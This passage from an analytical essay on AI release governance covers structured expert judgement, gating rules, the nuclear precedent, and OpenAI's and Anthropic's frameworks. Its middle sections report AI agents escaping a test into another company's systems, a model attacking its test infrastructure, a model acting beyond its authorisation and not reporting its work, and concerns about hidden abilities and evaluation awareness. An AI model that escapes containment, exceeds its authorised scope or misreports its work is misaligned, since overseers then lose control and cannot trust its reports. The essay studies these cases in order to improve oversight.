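METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review, which would make a purely favourable review hard to trust. But METR rejected the company's main evidence in this one, and Anthropic let it be published without redactions.

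In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting for" its research scientists and engineers. A reader can't tell whether "not close" means a 1% or a 20% chance, or what period that chance covers.

### A procedure for structured judgement

The following steps are meant to limit these errors. They are inferred from the studies above and have no track record in release decisions.

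1. An organiser writes the questions before the assessors see the gate's verdict. Each question names an event, a number, a date and the person who will find out what happened.
2. Every assessor gets the same file, with the gate's measurements and the context comparison but without the word "pass" or "block".
3. Working alone, each assessor writes down a probability, the reasons for it, and the one fact that would change it most.
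4. The organiser shows everyone the answers and opens the discussion with the largest disagreement. The group asks what one person knows that the others don't, and someone checks it.
5. The assessors rate again, and the organiser keeps both rounds.
6. Anyone who still disagrees signs a short dissent, which goes to whoever makes the final decision.
7. On the date in the question, someone outside the release team records the outcome and scores the ratings.

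Assessors may interpret a vague question such as "Is the telephone line safe?" in different ways, as some of Anthropic's respondents apparently did. The organiser can test a draft question by asking two people what evidence would settle it. If they name different evidence, the question needs rewriting.

The assessors here sign their answers, unlike those in the Delphi scoring of signals, who answer anonymously. Signatures make it easier to trace a fact to the person who knows it and harder to lose a dissent in a summary. They also expose a junior employee who disagrees with the head of product, so the organiser should collect all the first ratings before showing any of them, and someone outside the product team should decide the assessors' pay and promotion.

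### Three assessors and the telephone line

The hospital group's first plan for its telephone line was unacceptable because nobody would ring back the urgent callers whom the assistant missed. Suppose the group returns with a new plan, in which the provider lowers the cut-off for callers so that the assistant flags a fifth of them, and nurses ring back every flagged caller within an hour. In 200 recorded calls from people who needed urgent care, the assistant misses four, or 2%, at the new cut-off.

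The line takes 25,000 calls a month, and 250 of them are urgent, so the assistant should miss about five urgent callers a month. The provider and the hospital group agree to accept at most ten. The organiser asks: "If the line opens on 1 March as planned, what is the probability that more than ten urgent callers in the first month will wait over an hour to speak to a nurse?"

| Assessor | First rating | Main reason |
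| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical adviser | 10% | Five expected misses leave room for bad luck |
| Test lead | 20% | Live calls may be harder than recorded ones |
| Customer manager | 95% | Nobody rings back at night |

The average is 42%, which would suggest that the three are unsure, though none of them is. The median, 20%, would hide the customer manager's answer completely.

She works with the hospital group every week and has seen the staffing schedule. The nurses who ring callers back work from 7 am to 10 pm. She had assumed the other two knew this, but they had read "within an hour" in the plan and pictured an emergency department, which has nurses all night. Of the three, she has the strongest commercial reason to approve the plan and the least technical knowledge of the assistant, so she might never have spoken if the meeting had begun with the test results.

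The organiser asks the hospital for the rota and the call records. The rota confirms the hours, and the records show that a fifth of the calls arrive at night. The assistant should flag 245 of the 250 urgent callers, but about 49 of those would wait until morning. Adding the five it misses gives about 54 urgent callers a month, more than five times the limit. In the second round, all three assessors put the probability above 95%.

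The hospital group then offers to open the line only during the day. That leaves about 20,000 calls a month, 200 of them urgent, and about four expected misses. The assessors rate this version separately.

| Assessor | Rating for daytime only | Remaining concern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical adviser | 5% | None that would delay the opening |
| Customer manager | 10% | Nurses may fall behind on busy days |
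| Test lead | 30% | New call handlers may leave out symptoms |

This time, all three know that experienced staff handled the recorded calls and that the hospital is hiring new handlers. Their ratings differ because they disagree about how much this matters. In a signed dissent, the test lead asks for a trial in which actors phone the new handlers with 200 urgent cases. She says she will lower her rating to 10% if the assistant misses no more than four. The decision maker can now weigh this trial against a delay of perhaps two weeks.

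### Scoring the judgements later

The Brier score is a common measure for probabilities. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose the decision maker opens the daytime line without the trial and seven urgent callers wait over an hour. Seven is below the limit of ten, so the event did not happen. The clinical adviser scores 0.0025 (0.05²), the customer manager 0.01 and the test lead 0.09.

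The test lead has the worst score, but one outcome hardly shows that she was wrong, since she had put the chance of staying within the limit at 70%. It takes many questions to tell which assessors are better. If two people's average scores differ by 0.02, and the gap on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2, it takes about 400 questions to distinguish the difference from chance. At 20 questions a year, that would take 20 years, so a ranking made after one year mostly reflects luck.

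Gross overconfidence shows up much sooner. If an assessor gives a 5% chance to each of 20 unrelated events, about one should happen. Five or more would happen in only about one in 400 such sets, so an assessor with that record needs to rethink how they use small probabilities.

The organiser can give assessors faster feedback by adding questions whose answers will be known within days, such as how many callers the assistant will flag in the first week or how many of them will wait over an hour. These should not replace the question about harm, because an assessor may be good at predicting workloads but poor at predicting injuries.

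Scoring also requires the hospital to find the outcomes by matching its call records with later ambulance trips and admissions, including those at other hospitals when it can get the data.

A blocked release normally produces no outcome to score. The provider can sometimes get one by running the blocked version in shadow mode, where it processes live cases but nobody acts on the results. On the telephone line, nurses would keep speaking to every caller while the assistant recorded which callers it would have flagged. After a month, the provider could count the urgent callers the assistant would have missed and compare that number with the assessors' ratings. Shadow mode would not show how nurses behave once they rely on the flags.

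## Combining thresholds and human review in one decision

After these reviews, an assessor has the gate's results, a comparison of assumed and actual use, a scan log, an obligations register and several colleagues' probability ratings. Some of this evidence may support a release while the rest counts against it. The organisation therefore has to decide in advance whether the gate's result or the reviewers' judgement takes priority when they conflict.

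### Three rules for settling a disagreement

Under a binding gate, the threshold result determines every decision and reviewers can only comment. Under one-way review, reviewers may stop a release that the gate has passed, but they may not waive a block. Under an advisory gate, they may stop a release or waive a block.

Suppose a company considers 100 candidate releases, of which 10 are unsafe. The automated gate blocks seven of the unsafe candidates and five of the 90 safe ones, so 88 pass, including three unsafe ones. Reviewers then stop half of the unsafe candidates that passed and 5% of the safe ones. If reviewers can also waive blocks, they release 20% of the unsafe candidates that the gate blocked and 60% of the safe ones.

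The last column uses the earlier example's assumption that releasing an unsafe system does 20 times as much damage as holding back a safe one.

| Rule | Unsafe released | Safe released | Safe held back | Damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binding gate | 3 | 85 | 5 | 65 |
| One-way review | 1.5 | 80.75 | 9.25 | 39.25 |
| Advisory gate | 2.9 | 83.75 | 6.25 | 64.25 |

Under the advisory gate, reviewers catch 1.5 unsafe systems among those that passed the threshold but release 1.4 among those it blocked, so the company releases only 0.1 fewer unsafe systems than it would under the binding gate.

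These reviewers have some skill, since they waive blocks on safe candidates three times as often as on unsafe ones. But seven of the 12 blocked candidates are unsafe, compared with three of the 88 that passed, so releasing a blocked candidate is far more likely to be a mistake. About a third of the candidates they release by waiver are unsafe (1.4 of 4.4). For waivers to reduce the total damage, the reviewers would have to release no more than about 2% of the blocked unsafe candidates while still releasing 60% of the blocked safe ones.

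A worse gate would change the result. If the gate had blocked two unsafe candidates and 40 safe ones, the same reviewers would have waived blocks on 0.4 unsafe candidates and 24 safe ones. That is 60 safe releases for each unsafe one, which makes the waivers worthwhile at 20 to 1. But a gate with that many false alarms needs a better test or a different limit. Fixing the gate helps every later release, and the company can do it when no particular launch is at stake.

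The figures also depend on reviewers behaving the same way under all three rules, which they might not. Once reviewers can waive a block, a product manager with a launch date to meet has an incentive to ask for a waiver, and the studies of judges and hiring managers give little reason to expect most overrides to be good.

One-way review moves that pressure to the tests, because a team that can't get a waiver can ask for another run. If an unsafe candidate has a 20% chance of passing by luck, three attempts give it a 49% chance of passing at least once. The company should therefore allow a rerun only if the team has changed the candidate or can show what went wrong with the test, and should keep every result.

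### When blocking does more harm than releasing

Blocking an update leaves the old version in use. Suppose the gate blocks the version of the triage assistant that fixes the blood pressure error because the ratio of flag rates moved by 0.021, just over the tolerance of 0.02. The old version keeps ranking about 300 patients a year too low, or nearly six a week, while the provider investigates a difference that may be sampling error.

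One-way review therefore needs a narrow exception. Someone outside the release team should approve each waiver and record the harm that waiting would cause, the extra precaution that will apply, and the waiver's end date. In this case, the approver could allow the fix for 30 days while the provider measures the ratio on more patients. The company should also count its waivers. If it waives five of 12 blocks in a year, its gate is advisory in practice.

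### The nuclear precedent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has combined numerical limits with judgement since 1998, under its Regulatory Guide 1.174. A plant owner uses the guide to justify a change to its licensing basis, such as testing a backup pump every three months instead of every month. The owner uses a risk model to estimate how much the change would add to the core damage frequency, which is the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that seriously damage the fuel.

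| Added core damage frequency, per reactor-year | How the regulator treats the request |
| --- | --- |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it, unless the plant's total may be well above 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it if the owner can reasonably show that the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

A parallel set of limits, each ten times lower, applies to large early releases of radioactive material. The commission does not treat any of these limits as a strict cutoff, and its staff examine the uncertainties more closely when an estimate is near one.

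A low risk estimate is not enough for approval. The change must also comply with the regulations, unless the owner requests an exemption. It must preserve defence in depth, meaning several independent barriers that keep any single failure from leading to disaster. It must leave sufficient safety margins, and the owner must monitor the plant afterwards to check that the estimate was right.

Suppose an owner wants to remove one of two independent power supplies for a cooling system, and the modelled added risk is 5 in 10 million. The request meets the numerical limit, but the plant would then depend on a single supply. If that supply failed in a way the model had left out, the cooling system would have no backup. The defence-in-depth requirement protects against such unknown omissions, which can't be quantified in any risk model.

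On the same ground, an assessor could refuse to let low-scoring patients skip the nurse, however small the provider's estimate of the added risk.

The guide also calls for owners to track the combined effect of successive changes. A release gate that did this would catch the total drop of 0.07 from five updates that each lower the ratio of flag rates by 0.014.

Regulatory Guide 1.174 works much like one-way review, since a low risk estimate can't secure approval by itself and a high one nearly always prevents it. AI release decisions lack two of its advantages. Nuclear risk models draw on decades of records of failed pumps and valves, and a regulator decides whether to approve the plant owner's application, whereas an AI company mostly judges its own releases.

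### How OpenAI decides

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reads one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. It then assesses the residual risk and advises the company's leaders on whether the model is safe enough to deploy, as OpenAI explained when it updated its framework. The leaders can approve or reject its recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

OpenAI judged Astra's abilities first and then its safeguards. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that it had seen the answers in training, so the company built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public only between June and August. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and operating system, and it built working attacks on both. OpenAI concluded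 from these results that Astra had reached the Critical level.

Next, OpenAI had to decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test where a model could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI added monitoring that can stop a task, restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and judged Astra fit for release.

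The improvement is large, but the company had not published what refusal rate it would consider sufficient. If Astra had refused 85% of those requests, an outsider could not have said whether it should have failed. The refusal rate also describes only one of several layers of protection, so a fixed limit on it alone would not have been enough to decide that.

OpenAI has tightened its process since July, when its agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company needs an approach that goes beyond its current framework and covers training as well as release. A rule that applies only above some level of ability fails when the company misjudges a model's ability. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that monitoring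 had not been running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated it.

By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. That wording does not specify which decisions the group must review.

### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

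On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. Jain said that a model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is more useful but also more likely to do something nobody authorised. GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely to give up than earlier models.

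With GPT-4o in 2025, OpenAI had set aside its testers' unease because the measured results looked good. This time it held back a model despite an improvement that users would notice. This is good evidence that the company will accept some commercial cost because of a problem in a model's behaviour.

OpenAI's decision rule is harder to identify. The public statements don't give the threshold, the model's score or the role of the advisory group. The model may have failed to meet a fixed threshold, or people may have stopped it after it had passed. Outsiders therefore can't use the case to predict what OpenAI would do with a slightly better model, or with the same model if a competitor were about to overtake the company.

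### Anthropic's move from fixed commitments to risk reports

Anthropic's approach was at first closer to a binding gate. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, consisted of if-then commitments to introduce stricter safeguards once a model reached a certain ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks below acceptable levels.

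Anthropic had already loosened some of its numerical requirements. Its early policy required a safety margin between a tested model and a capability threshold, so that the next model would not cross the threshold after a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in October 2024 because it could not predict confidently how ability would grow with that increase. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that, at the same time, it found that one round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The delay probably mattered little, but weak tests are worse because they can make a model appear to be below a threshold it has crossed.

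Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026), which rewrote the whole policy, explains that fixed capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than the company expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

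Anthropic's other reason was competition. If one company paused while others continued with weaker protections, they would set the pace and the careful company would lose influence. Some safeguards might also be impossible for any company to put in place alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which described the security needed to stop the most capable states as "currently not possible".

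The new policy separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of its competitors from those it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires a public risk report every three to six months. Each report must describe the models' abilities, how they could cause harm, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) presents its argument as numbered claims, including one that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as the models having more evaluation awareness than the company believes.

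Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that competitors' models already pose, the board and the trust must both approve it. This is a sensible safeguard, since almost any company could use that argument for almost any release.

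Anthropic also sets public safety goals and grades them itself. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company completed one of them, an automated system for finding jailbreaks, ahead of a January 2027 deadline. Anthropic judged the system against the results of its own bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding jailbreaks.

### A threshold that proved hard to define

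Anthropic changed its policy four times between February and July 2026, and two of the changes concerned the threshold for automated AI research. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that the threshold means doubling the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. For example, if a developer normally triples both the computation it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms in a year, it makes a ninefold gain. At double the pace, it would make two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

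Version 3.4 covered a case where AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so the overall pace of progress stays level. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend would not point to runaway acceleration. The reasoning is defensible, but it makes the threshold harder to cross, and Anthropic adopted it when its models were approaching that threshold.

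In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that five days later, Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build, rather than on what it had seen from current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before Anthropic's statement to investors, concluded with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold.

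Zinner points out that both statements can be true, but they leave it unclear whether outside review is required. Version 3.4 requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a model that Anthropic considers to have crossed this threshold. If the company has crossed it through its expectations but no single model has, the requirement may not apply. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic also told investors that it had not always recognised faster progress promptly and that it was considering a policy change to preserve human control over the development of its models.

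### Whether a company can be trusted with discretion

Critics object that a company with this much discretion can move its own limit. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin raised a form of this objection with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin argued that the third version of the policy abandons any unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk.

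Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about OpenAI in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, which examines what the framework demands, encourages, allows and forbids. They found that it calls for tests of only a small minority of known AI risks and allows the chief executive to deploy models above the thresholds for stronger safeguards. Their title is stronger than it needs to be, since OpenAI does promise not to deploy a High-capability model until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. But the company's leaders decide what is sufficient, so how far the promise binds them depends on their own judgement.

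Amodei answered Calvin with a list of decisions that had required sacrifices from Anthropic, including delaying its Mythos model and filtering biology requests aggressively. Thezvi agrees that the sacrifices were substantial. GPT-6.1 Astra belongs on a similar list for OpenAI. These cases show that the companies have sometimes been willing to hold back, but not what the same leaders, or their successors, will do when they have to give up more. Amodei himself writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

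The companies' best reply is that a rigid limit on an ambiguous test is arbitrary. In the triage example, flagging two fewer patients would have changed the result from a pass to a block, and frontier thresholds are even vaguer. A company that stops whenever a poor test gives a high score will stop for the wrong reasons, and its staff may lose respect for the limit.

That reply justifies discretion in reading the evidence, but not in deciding what happens next. A company can commit to treating a threshold as crossed whenever it can't rule that out within, say, two weeks. Both companies have done something like this. Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards when it was unsure whether its models had passed the biology threshold, and OpenAI took precautions over Astra, saying it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. So ambiguity alone would not have forced Anthropic to give up a firm commitment.

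Competition is the more important reason. Even with perfect tests, Anthropic would not promise to stop alone. Under version 3.4, it commits to delaying a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for safety. This commitment applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and only while it believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to match its competitors' protections if it has strong evidence that all of them can make a strong case for safety. Otherwise, it is free to pause but has not promised to.

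Whether this is reasonable depends on what a lone pause would achieve. If other developers carried on, the world might gain little and lose a careful developer. If the pause made others more cautious, or gave governments a reason to act, it could achieve a lot. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a leading company can survive skipping one version, but it is weak evidence that one could survive a six-month pause.

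Some of these promises could be legally enforceable, because California requires a developer to follow its published framework. For OpenAI, that is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which overlaps with the Preparedness Framework but is separate from it. Calvin complains that Anthropic also wrote a separate, weaker document for legal compliance, with no binding provisions on models it uses internally. If a company makes its firmest promises only in a voluntary policy, the regulator can enforce only the vaguer ones in the legal document.

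### External review as a partial answer

An outside reviewer can at least tell the public when a company appears to have changed its limit. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers must have experience of how safety tests can mislead and no financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. They receive a nearly complete version of the risk report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

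METR's November review shows that this can work. METR saw internal data, interviewed staff, and disagreed with Anthropic on an important point. But Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the removed material was important to its findings. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that an account of what was speeding up the research could help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

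The review also came late. METR published it on 5 November, nearly four months after the date of the models it discussed, and by then Anthropic had released several more. A reviewer who reports after a release cannot stop it. Anthropic says it will try to have such reviews finished before the board and the trust see a report. That would help more than a longer report, because the people with the power to object could read the criticism first.

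The triage provider could use a much smaller outside review. A clinician from a hospital that does not use the assistant could spend a day reading the test file and write a two-page review before the decision. Unlike METR, the clinician could also have the power to send the release back once.

### Giving a decision an expiry date

Every release decision depends on facts that can change. The assessor should list the important ones and turn each into a review trigger that somebody can observe. For example, a hospital can count the patients who leave without seeing a nurse, so it could review the decision if more than 1% do so in any week. A trigger such as "the context changes" is useless because nobody will notice the day it happens.

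The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the AI Act, offers a good starting list. Developers who sign its safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a model report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. They must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the explanation. The code does not cover the triage provider, but its examples of such grounds apply to it with little change.

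| Grounds for an update under the code | Equivalent for the triage assistant |
| --- | --- |
| A condition that the developer named in advance has occurred | Patients begin to leave without seeing a nurse |
| The model's abilities, tendencies or access to tools change | The provider lets the assistant order blood tests |
| People use the model differently or build it into other systems | The hospital group connects it to an AI scribe |
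| A serious incident or near miss involves this model or a similar one | Another vendor's tool ranks an urgent patient too low |
| New evidence casts doubt on the tests | The 3,000 test cases turn out to contain no Spanish notes |

If the developer causes the change, it must finish the new assessment before the changed model reaches the market. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with a few exceptions. The fixed date matters because a list of triggers, like a list of risks, includes only what somebody thought of. Anthropic also gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed publicly.

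Each trigger needs an owner, a deadline and a fallback that takes effect if the owner hasn't resolved the matter in time. For example, when OpenAI's monitoring of its research models flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages three teams. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Without such a default, an unanswered alert would let the activity continue.

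The fallback has to suit the trigger. If a new version causes problems, the hospital can return to the previous one, but that won't help if both contain the same flawed software library or depend on a nurse the hospital has reassigned. The fallback should also be as narrow as the problem allows. Anthropic had to suspend Claude Fable 5 for everybody because it couldn't suspend it for only some users. The hospital should practise each fallback once, since nurses who have relied on the flags for a year may be slower without them.

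### The decision on the triage assistant

The provider has fixed the blood pressure error, and the candidate still passes the gate. But the provider accepts at most five unnoticed severe failures a year. Even if nurses notice 95% of failures, 3,000 test cases without a severe failure can't rule out ten unnoticed ones across the hospital group's 200,000 cases.

The assessor uses one-way review to narrow the release to departments that handle 80,000 cases a year. Based on the same evidence, these departments would have at most 80 severe failures a year, of which four would go unnoticed, one below the limit. If 1% of patients left without seeing a nurse, the number of unnoticed failures would rise to about 4.8, still within the limit. The limit applies only to the new version, and the other departments keep the current version and its existing risk.

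To extend the release to all 200,000 cases with the same margin, the provider needs 7,500 test cases without a severe failure. With 6,000, it would only just meet the limit.

**Release decision: triage assistant, 1 December 2026**

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Decision | Release to emergency departments with 80,000 cases a year; other departments keep the current version |
| Gate | Pass on all five checks, rerun after the blood pressure fix |
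| Main uncertainty | Up to 80 severe failures a year, four of them unnoticed, at 95% confidence |
| Accepted limit | Five unnoticed severe failures a year from this version |
| Conditions | Emergency patients only; a nurse sees every patient; the assistant displays a flag and takes no action |
| Not covered | The telephone line, which needs its own decision before 1 March |
| Assessors' ratings | Chance of more than two unnoticed severe failures by 1 June: 5%, 5% and 15% |
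| Dissent | Customer manager: nurses who move between departments will see two versions. Response: show the version on screen |
| Wider release | After 4,500 more test cases without a severe failure |
| Approved by | Chief medical officer, who does not report to the product team |
| Expires | 1 June 2027; departments return to the previous version unless the approver renews the decision |

| Review trigger | Owner | Time limit | Fallback if unresolved |
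| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 1% of patients leave without seeing a nurse in any week | Clinical adviser | Two days | Hide the scores; nurses set the order themselves |
| Anyone finds a severe failure in live use | Test lead | One day | Return to the previous version |
| Attackers exploit the letter library at any hospital | Security lead | Four hours | Stop opening letters; nurses read them |
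| The hospital group plans a trial of AI scribes | Customer manager | Before the trial starts | Keep scribe notes out of the assistant |
| A new EU standard or guideline changes the evidence required | Legal lead | 30 days | No wider release |
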